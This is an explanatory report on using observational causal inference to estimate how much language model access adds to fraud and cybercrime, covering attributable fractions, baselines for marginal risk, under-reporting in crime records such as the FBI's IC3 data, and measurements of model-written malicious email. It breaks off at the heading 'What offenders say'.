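# Attributing real-world harms to language model access with observational causal inference

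## What it means to say that model access caused a harm

Observational causal inference uses statistics to estimate the effect of one thing on another from records of what happened, without an experiment. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many lung cancers smoking causes, because they can't randomly assign people to smoke. Researchers and governments now want to know how much fraud, cybercrime and weapons violence would not have happened, or would have done less damage, if the perpetrators had had no language model to use.

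A language model is a computer program that uses patterns learned from a very large body of text to produce new text, such as emails, translations or software. During training, an algorithm adjusts the program's many internal numbers, called weights, until the output comes close to what the developer wants. Current models also handle images and operate computers, so *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI". A model's ability to write messages can help a fraudster reach victims as well as a sales office reach customers.

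"Access" means the ability to use a given model at a given time, whether or not the person ever does. Most people use a hosted service, which is a website or phone app that the provider runs. Customers can also use a programming interface, which lets their own software send requests to the model. In both cases the model stays on computers the provider controls, so the provider can see what users ask for and can close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model privately, and the developer can't see how those copies are used or recall them. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites can delete the files, which deters casual users, but copies that people have already made stay in circulation. Access to an open-weight model therefore has a start date but no end date.

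Researchers cannot use the best method for measuring the effect of access, which would be to randomly give half of a group of fraudsters a model, bar the other half and count the victims of each. Offenders do not enrol in research, no ethics board would approve giving them a tool they intend to use for fraud, and the barred half could simply download an open-weight model. The closest alternative is an uplift trial, which randomly gives some volunteers a model and measures how much better they do at a task, but the volunteers commit no crimes. In weapons research, even these trials can conflict with national security law and arms treaties. Researchers therefore have to rely on records of the harm that real offenders did, with whatever access they happened to have.

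### Potential outcomes

Suppose a person might commit a fraud this year. Y(1) is that person's outcome with access to a model, and Y(0) is the same person's outcome without it, where 1 means a fraud and 0 means none. *Graphical comparisons of relative disease burden across multiple risk factors*, a paper on disease statistics, describes such a pair as the outcomes in two almost identical universes that differ only in the exposure (here, model access) and its consequences. If Y(0) is 0 and Y(1) is 1, access caused the fraud. If both are 1, the person would have defrauded someone anyway, and access added no fraud, even if the model wrote every word of the fraudulent emails. Each person lives in only one of the two universes, so nobody can observe both outcomes, and the unobserved one is called the counterfactual.

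Individual effects are out of reach for that reason, but averages sometimes are not. The average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a group, written E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. It is tempting to estimate it by comparing the fraud rate among people who have a model with the rate among people who do not. That difference has two parts:

observed difference = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | access] + ( E[Y(0) | access] − E[Y(0) | no access] )

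The simple difference in outcomes between people with and without model access combines the effect of access on those who have it with the gap that would separate the two groups even if neither had a model. People who go out of their way to get a model for crime are probably already more active or more skilled criminals, so the simple comparison would overstate the model's effect by including harm they would have caused without it.

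Anything that affects both access and harm in this way is a confounder. So is anything that changes at the same time as access, which is the more common problem when researchers compare one year with the next. In computer security, for example, Bengio and colleagues note that a rise in observed attacks could come from AI assistance or equally from better detection.

An effect is "identified" if unlimited data of the available kind, together with stated assumptions, would determine a single value for it. Randomisation identifies the average effect because it makes the second part of the formula zero on average. Without randomisation, a researcher needs some other argument for why that part is zero, or for how large it is. Collecting more confounded records makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

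For a whole country the outcome of interest is a total. The marginal contribution of access is

M = H(1) − H(0)

where H(1) is the harm that occurred with access as it was, and H(0) is the harm that would have occurred in the same place and period without it, other tools remaining available. The unit can be crimes, money or lives. Working with totals has the advantage of catching effects that pass between people, as when one fraudster with a model writes scripts for ten others who have none. M can also be negative, if banks and network defenders gain more from the models than offenders do.

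### Usage share, marginal contribution and attributable fraction

People often confuse the share of harms that involved a language model with the share that model access caused. Suppose a country has 1,000 frauds in a year and the offenders used a language model in 300 of them. Suppose also that 240 of those 300 would have happened anyway, with emails the offender wrote by hand or copied from an old template. The usage share is 30%, but the marginal contribution is the other 60 frauds, or 6% of the total. A newspaper that reported the 30% as "fraud caused by AI" would overstate the model's contribution by a factor of five.

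The share of frauds that involved a model doesn't determine the marginal contribution of model access. If 300 frauds were model-assisted, the marginal contribution could be anything from none to 300, depending on how many would have happened anyway. The usage share is an upper limit only if access leads to fraud solely through use of a model in the fraud itself. If novices learn fraud from a model and then commit it without one, the marginal contribution can exceed the usage share.

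The share of effort that a model automated also doesn't show whether access to the model caused the harm. Bengio and colleagues cite a developer's report from November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. That figure is consistent with an attacker who, without the models, would have hired two assistants and broken in anyway, and with one who would have given up.

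Epidemiologists have a standard measure for the share of cases that would not have occurred without an exposure, the attributable fraction:

AF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the exposed share of the population and RR, the risk ratio, is the rate of the outcome among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. *Diabetes and tuberculosis* uses the formula to estimate how far tuberculosis would fall if diabetes disappeared. To derive the formula, let r be the rate among unexposed people. The rate is then r × RR among exposed people and r(1 + p(RR − 1)) in the whole population. Removing the exposure lowers the population's rate to r, and AF is that fall divided by the starting rate.

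To apply the formula to the invented frauds, suppose 9,400 people were in a position to commit one, and exposure means using a model. Of these, 2,400 used a model and committed 300 frauds, a rate of 12.5%, while the other 7,000 committed 700, a rate of 10%. The risk ratio is 1.25, p is 25.5%, and the formula gives 6%, as it should. Because p is the share of people who used a model, entering the 30% of frauds committed by model users would wrongly give 7%. Crime records cover crimes, not everyone who could have committed one, so another version is often easier to use: the exposed share of cases multiplied by (RR − 1)/RR. Here that is 0.30 × 0.20, again 6%. *Body mass index–measured adiposity and population attributability of associated factors*, a health survey from Cameroon, uses this version because it stays valid under confounding, provided the risk ratio has been adjusted for the confounders.

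Most of the difficulty lies in that proviso. The figure of 240 is right only if model users, without a model, would have offended at the same 10% rate as everyone else. Suppose instead that they were more active criminals who would have committed 280 frauds without help. The counts would still be 1,000 frauds, 300 of them with a model, and the observed risk ratio would still be 1.25, so the counts can't distinguish the two cases. But the marginal contribution would now be 20 frauds, or 2%, and the causal risk ratio would be only 1.07. With that corrected ratio, the second version of the formula gives the right 2%, and the first gives 1.8%.

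Access also needs to be distinguished from use. If all 9,400 people could have opened an account and 2,400 did, the original 60 extra frauds amount to 2.5 per hundred users but only 0.6 per hundred people with access. If exposure means access, everyone in this example is exposed, so p becomes 1 and the formula reduces to (RR − 1)/RR, but there is no unexposed group from which to estimate RR. This is close to the normal situation for a hosted chatbot open to the public.

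Using a model may also have little effect. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue against treating a model's score on a hacking test as a measure of danger, because risk also depends on how many attackers adopt the tool and what they achieve with it. Their example is phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money. Models write such messages cheaply and well, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and an industry group's count fell abruptly when a provider of free domain names shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing emails is probably not what limits phishing, though they acknowledge that slow adoption would produce the same figures. Either explanation could be right, and the figures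 come from a period when models were much weaker than today's.

Counting crimes can also miss an increase in the harm each one does, which could be large even if model access added no crimes. Suppose each hypothetical fraud costs the victim $1,000 when the offender works without a model and $1,500 when the offender uses one. Actual losses are then $1.15 million. Without models, there would have been 940 frauds at $1,000 each, or $940,000 in losses. The marginal contribution of model access is therefore $210,000, or about 18% of all losses, compared with 6% of all frauds. More than half of that $210,000 comes from the 240 model-assisted frauds that would have happened anyway.

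### Compared with what?

Everything so far depends on what "without access" means. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, a public health methods paper, expresses the attributable fraction as a comparison between people's actual exposure and an alternative chosen by the analyst, of which zero exposure is one of many. For language models, this choice can change the estimate severalfold, as continuing the invented example shows.

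| What would have been different | Frauds in that case | Marginal contribution to the actual 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a language model, banks included | 960 | 40 |
| Offenders have web search but no model | 940 | 60 |
| Offenders have only the models of two years earlier | 985 | 15 |
| One provider withdraws its model and rivals stay | 998 | 2 |

The first two rows differ because removing all models also takes them away from the banks that use them to catch fraud. Web search is the usual comparison in uplift trials, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives it as an example when advising policymakers to consider whether models add risk beyond that of earlier technology. Limiting offenders to older models is closer to a "pre-AI" baseline, for which *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives 2023-level technology as an example.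 Only withdrawing a single provider's model calls for a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

The effect in the last row is small only if offenders can move to a rival. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines the closely related claim that a company adds no misuse risk by weakening its safeguards once an equally capable rival has weaker ones. The claim holds if bad actors know about the rival model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues think the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely. Whether withdrawing one model leaves harm unchanged depends on the same conditions, and a capable open-weight model makes the switch harder to prevent.

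If two equally good models are on the market and either is enough to enable the same 60 frauds, removing one prevents none of them, but removing both prevents all 60. Each model has a marginal contribution of zero and the pair has one of 60, so contributions measured one model at a time need not add up to the contribution of the technology. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who develops cancer after employment at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. No single company's precautions would have prevented the cancer, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every company liable. Meta's 2025 safety framework reserved its "critical" label for a model if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, that test excludes both of two interchangeable models.

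Comparing each release only with the one before it also hides the total increase in harm over time. If ten releases each raise harm by 2%, together they raise it by about 22%, but each comparison shows only 2%. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this the "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially, especially for open-weight releases, which no one can withdraw.

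Which of the four rows is correct depends on the question. A legislature that wants to know how the technology has affected crime needs one of the first two, and a regulator deciding whether to suspend a single service needs the last. An estimate that doesn't state its comparison is hard to use for either purpose.

### The marginal-risk framework and what followed

The current demand for such comparisons grew out of a dispute over open-weight models. By early 2024, many papers had warned that criminals would misuse these models, often by showing that a model could produce something dangerous. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that what matters is marginal risk, which is how much these models increase the risk to society compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, a model that recites facts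 about a pathogen adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that already exists without open models, describes the defences already in place, gives evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies against these steps, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found six incomplete. They concluded that these six studies could not by themselves show an increase in risk, but did not call them wrong.

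In their own trial runs, they judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users can tune an open image generator to a particular person and share the results with no technical skill. They judged the risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, and knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded at this with open models. But two years later, Bengio and colleagues named the discovery of software flaws as an area with particularly strong evidence that AI gives meaningful help, so a model's marginal contribution depends on the period as well as on the comparison.

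The framework is a checklist and does not specify how to calculate H(0). The idea has still spread quickly, both in policy advice and in the industry's own rules. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. However, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most current evaluations still do not systematically measure models against a baseline.

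The most developed attempt to quantify the difference is *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Its method breaks a type of attack into steps and estimates each step for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, case reports and specialists' judgement. It then repeats the estimates with language models available, and the difference is the marginal risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe this line of work and its application to nine models of cyber risk in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. The subtraction is the same as in M = H(1) − H(0), but a risk modeller estimates the world without language models from history and has to project the world with them, partly from their test scores, while an observational study starts from the harm that occurred with language models in use and has to reconstruct the world without them.

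The two kinds of evidence could be used to check each other, though Ziosi and colleagues list combining usage data, incident reports, test results and uplift studies as an unsolved problem. A more basic problem is the shortage of observational data. Bengio and colleagues describe systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime as limited, partly because victims are too embarrassed or too afraid of further harm to report it. Researchers therefore have incomplete data even on H(1), the harm that did take place.

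## Crime and incident records, and how reporting distorts them

Crime records count reported crimes, which are only some of the crimes that occur. Before a fraud appears in an official total, the victim has to notice it, decide to report it and pick an agency, and an official has to file it under the right heading. Some cases are lost at each step, and the losses vary from year to year. A record's reporting rate is the fraction of harmful events that reach it, and a researcher who ignores this rate can mistake a change in reporting for a change in crime.

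### Who reports, and who is missing

| Record | Who reports, and why | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Police and complaint data | Victims who want their money back or the offender caught | Victims who are unaware, ashamed or expect no help |
| Industry fraud databases | Banks and other member firms, to warn one another | Firms that are not members, and their customers |
| Breach notifications | Organisations that hold personal data, because the law requires it | Organisations that never detect the break-in or judge it too minor to report |
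| Crowd-sourced abuse lists | Network administrators and scam victims who volunteer, to warn others | Anyone who has not heard of the list |
| Security vendors' counts | Software on customers' machines, automatically | Everyone who does not buy the product, and attacks it fails to recognise |
| AI incident databases | Volunteers and software that collect news stories | Incidents that no journalist covered or in which nobody noticed the AI |

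Anyone can file a complaint online with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), but people who lost a lot seem much more likely to do so. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses, an average of $20,699 per complaint. ONS, Britain's statistics office, instead interviews a sample of households about crime. Its *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales* (2026) reports that when victims of fraud lost money, they lost less than £250 in 70% of cases and £10,000 or more in only 1%. The countries and the mix of crimes differ, but the American complaints probably leave out many small losses. Banks also fully refunded 85% of the British victims who lost money to bank and card fraud, and a refunded customer has little reason to complain to anyone else.

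Some victims don't report a fraud because they don't yet know about it. In 2025 an FBI operation contacted 3,780 people who were paying into fake cryptocurrency investments, and 78% of them were unaware that it was a scam. Many would presumably have found out when they tried to withdraw their money, so the share of victims who never find out is probably lower, but the total of reports for 2025 still omits those who find out in 2026.

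Records of attacks on companies have other gaps. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a computer system until the owner pays. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded 3,611 ransomware complaints and $32 million in losses for 2025. The loss figure normally leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs. Some companies report no loss amount, and others report directly to an FBI field office, so the center doesn't count them. The FBI describes the resulting loss figure as artificially low.

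Counts in industry databases depend on who belongs to them. In the year to March 2025, fraud reports from Cifas, a British fraud-prevention body, rose by 10%, while those from the banking body UK Finance fell by 2% and those from the public fell by 4%. The ONS warns that changes in the two bodies' membership affect such comparisons. So when Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* reports more than 220,000 Cifas cases in six months, the record could come from more fraud, more members or members who look harder for fraud. Security vendors' counts have the same weakness, and vendors also have a commercial interest in publishing alarming figures. Crowd-sourced lists, such as AbuseIPDB for internet addresses behind attacks and Chainabuse for cryptocurrency scams, grow whenever more volunteers join.

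Although AI incident databases seem the closest match for a study of language models, they record only harms that involve AI, so a researcher can't use them to see whether AI-assisted fraud added to other fraud or replaced it. Bengio and colleagues report that most evidence on harm from AI-generated content comes from such databases, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD monitor, rather than from systematic measurement or studies of whole populations. They find little expert agreement on, for example, how common AI-enabled extortion is. Monthly incidents involving AI-generated content in the OECD monitor have risen a great deal since 2021, but journalists' interest in AI has also grown, which may explain part of the rise. Some harms may also get less coverage now, since a voice-cloning scam that made the news in 2021 might be too ordinary to report today.

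### When reporting changes and crime does not

Let R be the number of events a record contains for a given year, H the true number, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) the reporting rate. Then

R = ρ × H

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so from one year to the next

change in log R = change in log ρ + change in log H

IC3 complaints rose by 17%, from 859,532 in 2024 to 1,008,597 in 2025. If the share of victims who report stayed the same, crime also rose by 17%. If that share rose from 10% to 11%, crime rose by about 7%. A rise from 10% to 11.7% would account for the whole increase in complaints, and a fall from 10% to 9% would mean that crime rose by 30%. The complaint totals alone are not enough to tell these cases apart.

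Changes of this size do occur within a year. Brame, Turner and Paternoster (2012), in *Surveying Residential Burglaries*, note that the share of American household burglaries reported to the police fell from 59% in 2010 to 52% in 2011, a relative fall of 12%. Burglary is an old crime and people know whom to call about it, so reporting of a newer crime such as online fraud could easily be less stable.

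Under-reporting does not distort the percentage change in crime if the reporting rate is constant. *The Impact of Measurement Error in Regression Models* (Pina-Sánchez, Buil-Gil and colleagues, 2023) treats recorded crime as true crime multiplied by an error, as above, and shows that using the logarithm of recorded crime as the outcome can remove the bias. Suppose victims report a tenth of crimes and some factor causes 1,000 more. Records would contain only 100 more, but the percentage increase would be correct because the baseline is also recorded at a tenth of its true level. The method works only if the reporting rate is unrelated to the factor under study.

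With language models, that condition is doubtful. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that consumer complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than complaints people wrote themselves. If fraud victims also ask a chatbot where to report and let it draft the complaint, access to models raises the reporting rate, and complaints can rise even if fraud doesn't. News coverage of AI scams could have the same effect. But if models make frauds more convincing, fewer victims will realise what happened, and the reporting rate will fall. It isn't clear which effect is larger, and both would begin at about the same time as any effect on crime itself.

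Record-keepers also change their methods. Phishing complaints to IC3 from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while total phishing complaints fell by more than a third. Criminals are unlikely to have shifted to older targets on that scale in two years, so the cause is probably a change in how complainants fill in the form or how staff classify the answers. In Britain, police replaced the public reporting service, Action Fraud, with Report Fraud in December 2025. Unlike the old system, the new one classifies Cifas reports as crimes if they meet the official counting rules. ONS then left recorded fraud and cybercrime out of a crime bulletin while police aligned the old data with the new. An analysis of trends through December 2025 that doesn't allow for the switch can mistake a change in recording for a change in crime.

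### The FBI's first count of AI-related complaints

The 2025 report is the first in the centre's nearly 25-year history to include a section on artificial intelligence, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FBI labelled 22,364 complaints "AI Related", which was 2.2% of the total. They involved $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of that, followed by fraudulent emails that trick businesses into sending payments at $30 million, and fake technical support and romance scams at about $19 million each. People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints but lost $352 million, nearly two-fifths of the money.

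The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so a complaint could qualify because the victim put money into a fake AI company, whatever tools the fraudster used. Analysts review complaints and add such labels "as appropriate", but the FBI does not publish how they decide. The label also covers cloned voices and faked videos, which language models do not produce. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime accounts for only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints and $799 million of the $893 million in reported losses. It therefore omits 40% of AI-related complaints, while the main table of crime types omits about a quarter of all complaints.

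The FBI suggests that the figure is too low. It notes that investment fraud as a whole cost more than $8 billion and takes the gap to show that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't support it, because the gap would be the same if fraudsters had used AI in only 7% of investment fraud by value and every victim had noticed.

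The types of crime that get the label are better evidence of under-counting. About 6% of investment fraud complaints have it, compared with 0.5% for business email fraud and 0.4% for phishing. Writing emails is among the easiest uses of a language model, and the FBI's description of business email fraud begins with chat generators that imitate a chief executive. Investment fraudsters use faked videos of celebrities, which a victim may later recognise as fake, so the label seems to depend on what victims can notice.

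Victims see little of how offenders use text models. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people who chatted for five minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time, even though they knew they might be talking to a machine. A fraudster may also use a model to translate a script, research a target or write the code for a fake website, none of which shows in the message the victim receives. In the British survey, victims had no contact with the offender in 79% of frauds, typically because someone had used their card or account details. These victims can't tell from a bank statement whether a model helped to steal the details.

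### Correcting the label for error

If the error rates of a label are known, a short formula recovers the true share. Sensitivity is the fraction of real AI cases that get the label. Specificity is the fraction of other cases that correctly go without it, so 1 − specificity is the rate of false labels. The labelled complaints are a mixture of the two:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

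Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If victims and analysts recognise half of the AI cases and never mislabel other cases as AI, the true share is 0.022 / 0.5, or about 4%. If they recognise only a tenth of the AI cases and mislabel 0.5% of the others, the share is 0.017 / 0.095, or about 18%.

| AI cases recognised | Other cases wrongly labelled | True share implied by an observed 2.2% |
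|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 2.2% |
| 50% | none | 4.4% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 18% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 38% |

A small rate of false labels matters because cases without AI may far outnumber cases with it. In the third row, 2% of about a million complaints is about 20,000, nearly the whole of the FBI's AI category, so the official figure could be too high as well as too low. Assuming that real AI cases are more likely than others to get the label, the 2.2% alone is compatible with any true share from zero (if all the labels are false) to 100% (if victims recognise one case in 45).

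The contrast between investment fraud and phishing suggests that using one pair of error rates for all crimes would also be wrong. *A Unified Bayesian Framework for Modeling Measurement Error in Multinomial Data* has a similar problem in its 2023 analysis of crimes recorded by police in Colorado, and concedes that it is somewhat unrealistic to assume that every crime is equally likely to be mistaken for every other. Correcting each type of fraud separately and then adding up the results would be better, but that requires a sensitivity for each type, which the FBI does not publish.

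Error rates can also change over time. If victims learn to spot AI in 20% of cases instead of 10%, the number of correctly labelled complaints doubles with no change in what offenders do. This will make the FBI's AI-related total for 2026 hard to compare with the one for 2025.

Even a perfect correction gives only the share of complaints that involve AI, which can differ from the share of crimes that do. Suppose the true share of complaints is 4.4%, but victims of AI-assisted fraud report half as often as other victims because the fraud is harder to notice. The share of actual frauds is then about 8.4%. This figure still includes frauds that would have happened without AI, so it doesn't measure how many frauds AI access added.

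### Estimating the reporting rate from outside the record

Reporting rates can't be calculated from police records alone, because the records omit crimes that police never learned of. The most direct way to estimate them is a victimisation survey, which asks a random sample of people what crimes they experienced, whether or not they told the police. Reporting varies widely between crimes. According to figures that Pina-Sánchez and colleagues take from the survey for England and Wales, police came to know of 90% of motor vehicle thefts but only 37% of property crimes in general.

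For fraud and hacking, the survey and the official record have recently moved in opposite directions. In the year to March 2025, the survey estimate of fraud rose by 31% to 4.2 million incidents, while the frauds recorded by Action Fraud fell by 4% to 299,046. This implies that the reporting rate fell by 27% (0.96/1.31 = 0.73). For computer misuse, which covers hacking and viruses, the survey estimate fell by 32% to 692,000 incidents while the recorded number rose by 36% to 55,576, so the implied reporting rate doubled from about 4% to 8%. These figures are rough because the survey is a sample, excludes businesses and covers the 12 months before each interview, which do not match the recording year exactly. A researcher with only the Action Fraud data would have concluded that fraud was falling slightly and hacking was rising sharply, when both were probably moving the other way.

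ONS has since estimated that there were 4.5 million fraud incidents in the year to June 2026, up 11%, and 817,000 computer misuse incidents, up 23% but still less than half the 2017 level. The survey has its own weaknesses. It leaves out companies, tourists and people in care homes or student halls. Only 48% of the households approached took part in the year to March 2026, far fewer than in the past, although ONS found that this had little effect on the quality of its estimates. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023), which uses the American survey to correct police data for unreported crime, adds that respondents forget, misremember and sometimes lie.

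A survey of victims can count frauds they did not report, but not frauds they never noticed. It also can't show how the offender worked, so it can't count the frauds that used model-written emails. Surveys work better when the victim can recognise the AI. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which about 2% said that someone had made sexual images of them without their consent.

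Capture-recapture is an alternative that needs no survey. Biologists use it to count fish. They mark a first catch, return it to the lake and see how many marked fish turn up in a second. With two lists of victims, the estimate is

N = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both

If 1,000 victims complained to one agency, 1,500 to another and 300 to both, the estimated total is 5,000. The United States has two suitable lists, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the FBI collect fraud complaints separately. The FTC's total for investment fraud in 2025 was $7.9 billion, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, and the FBI's was $8.6 billion, but this similarity does not show how many victims are on both lists. Counting them would require matching individual complaints, and every missed match makes the estimate too high. If clerks recognised only 150 of the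 300 people in the example, the estimate would double to 10,000.

The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. Fraud victims break this assumption, because a person angry enough to complain to one agency will often complain to the next, and advice pages encourage them to. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. The method also misses people who would never report to anyone. If there were another 5,000 victims who didn't know they had been cheated, the lists in the example would be the same, and the estimate would still be 5,000.

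Another approach is to check crimes that language models should not affect, which statisticians call negative control outcomes. If recorded cases of those crimes also rise as models spread, something other than models is raising the numbers, perhaps more complete reporting. IC3 complaints about investment fraud rose by 52% between 2024 and 2025, but this may not be an effect of AI, because complaints about credit card and cheque fraud rose by 46%, and complaints about threats of violence, which people can easily make without a language model, rose by 255%. Complaints about phishing, which models should make much easier, fell by 1%.

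Negative controls are much better at revealing a problem with a comparison than at correcting it. Using one to correct the rise in investment fraud requires assuming that the control crime did not really change and that reporting of both crimes grew in the same proportion. With card fraud as the control, investment fraud truly grew by a factor of 1.52 / 1.46, or about 4%. With threats of violence as the control, the same calculation gives a fall of 57%. At least one of these controls must be bad, and possibly both. Card fraud is not fully isolated from the effect of models, since thieves get card numbers by phishing, and threats may have risen for political reasons or because the FBI classified them differently. British figures also cast doubt on the assumption of proportional reporting, since the implied reporting rates for fraud and computer misuse moved in opposite directions in the same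 year at the same agency.

### Bounds instead of a single number

When the reporting rate is uncertain, a researcher can state a range for it and calculate the resulting range of true values. Brame and colleagues did this for burglaries in ten cities in North Carolina. They adjusted each city's count slightly for burglaries that police had filed under more serious crimes, then divided it by the highest and lowest reporting rates consistent with the national survey. Police in Charlotte recorded 13% fewer burglaries in 2011 than in 2010. The bounds on the actual number were 11,742 to 13,396 in 2010 and 11,496 to 13,236 in 2011, which overlap almost completely, so burglary may have fallen, risen or stayed the same. In Asheville, where recorded burglaries rose by 21%, the bounds rose from 735 to 838 in 2010 to 1,004 to 1,156 in 2011, so the increase was real if the city's reporting rate was within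 the national range. Local rates could well fall outside that range, so even these bounds may be too narrow.

The same calculation for IC3 shows that a little uncertainty about the reporting rate can hide a trend. Suppose that between 10% and 12% of American cybercrimes were reported to IC3 in each year. The true number was then between 7.2 and 8.6 million in 2024 and between 8.4 and 10.1 million in 2025. These ranges overlap, so a 17% rise in complaints does not establish that crime rose. Here, a limit on how much the reporting rate can change is more useful than a range for its level. If the rate changed by no more than a tenth of its value between the two years, crime rose by between 7% and 30%, whatever its level was.

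Official estimates of money lost have even wider ranges. The FTC (2025) recorded $2.4 billion in fraud losses among Americans aged 60 and over in 2024, four times as much as in 2020. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*, the agency estimates that the true loss was between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method. For adults of all ages, the FTC's upper figure is $195.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. *The Scam Economy* (2026), by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates losses of at least $119 billion a year, compared with $16.6 billion reported to the FBI in 2024. Much of the growth in reported losses comes from people who lost more than $100,000, so a modest change in how often they report can change the national total by billions.

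Bounds on the share of complaints that involved AI also have to allow for labeling errors. If between 10% and 50% of AI cases are labeled as such, and at most 0.5% of other complaints are wrongly given that label, the true share is between about 3% and 22%. Better records of victims' complaints would not narrow that range much, because the missing information is about what offenders did. Researchers have to look for it in the messages offenders send and the accounts they use.

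## Measuring how much offenders use language models

Evidence of offenders' own use of language models comes from malicious emails archived by security companies, forum posts in which offenders discuss their methods, what some former scam workers tell researchers, and AI companies' records of the accounts they ban. Usage shares from these sources range from 14% to 100%, mostly because the sources cover different offenders and define use differently.

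### Model-written email

The most careful measurement so far covers malicious email. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of messages that filters from the security company Barracuda Networks had caught. The messages date from February 2022 to April 2025, according to the trade site Channel Insider.

Nobody knows for certain whether a person or a model wrote a given fraudulent email, so researchers can't check a detector's results against known answers. Hao and colleagues worked around this by using emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Attackers almost certainly wrote those emails without a language model, so the share that a detector flags is an estimate of its false-alarm rate. The researchers also generated a varied set of emails with language models to measure how much model-written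 text each detector caught.

Hao and colleagues ran three detectors on the collection, and all three flagged a steadily growing share of emails after ChatGPT's release, especially of spam. For their main estimate, they used the detector whose flags were most likely to be right. By that estimate, language models wrote at least 51% of spam and at least 14% of business email fraud (usually called business email compromise) in April 2025.

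These are lower limits, because a cautious detector misses some model-written emails. Suppose a detector flags 51% of spam, and that it wrongly flags 1% of human-written messages and catches 80% of model-written ones. The formula that corrects the FBI's AI label then gives a true share of (0.51 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or 63%.

The method assumes that human-written fraud still looks the way it did in 2022. If people have picked up phrases from the model-written text they read, the false-alarm rate will have risen since calibration, and the estimate will be too high. The estimate will be too low if attackers use newer models that write less like the researchers' test emails. Gradual changes in how people write seem unlikely to explain a rise in the estimate to half of all spam in two and a half years, though they could matter more for the 14% estimate.

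A bigger uncertainty is that the collection contains only emails that Barracuda caught. Suppose its filters stop 98% of human-written spam but only 95% of model-written spam. If models wrote 51% of the spam it caught, they wrote 52% of all the spam sent but 73% of the spam that reached someone's inbox. The share also counts emails rather than spammers, so one prolific spammer who adopts a model can raise it more than a hundred small spammers who do the same. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) notes that most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken. The share could be quite different in a country like Finland, where foreign fraudsters used to need someone who could write Finnish.

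Hao and colleagues found signs that attackers use models to polish their emails and to produce several versions of the same message. The emails that the detectors flagged were more formal than the human-written ones, with fewer grammatical errors and more sophisticated language. Some spam messages looked like rewordings of one another, which Barracuda compares to marketers testing which wording gets more clicks. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Hao said that attackers mainly want to get past spam filters and remove mistakes, and in a statement from Columbia Engineering he said that attackers were not changing their strategies. This matters for attributing harm to model access, because a spammer who has a model correct a finished draft would probably have sent the draft anyway.

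A newer figure is much weaker evidence. Darktrace, another security company, found that 33% of the malicious emails it observed in 2025 were longer than 1,000 characters. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, takes this as a sign of probable language model use. Length is a poor indicator, because fraudsters wrote long emails before ChatGPT and models can also write short ones. An analyst would need to know what share of malicious emails were that long in 2021 to estimate language model use from the 33% even roughly.

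### What offenders say

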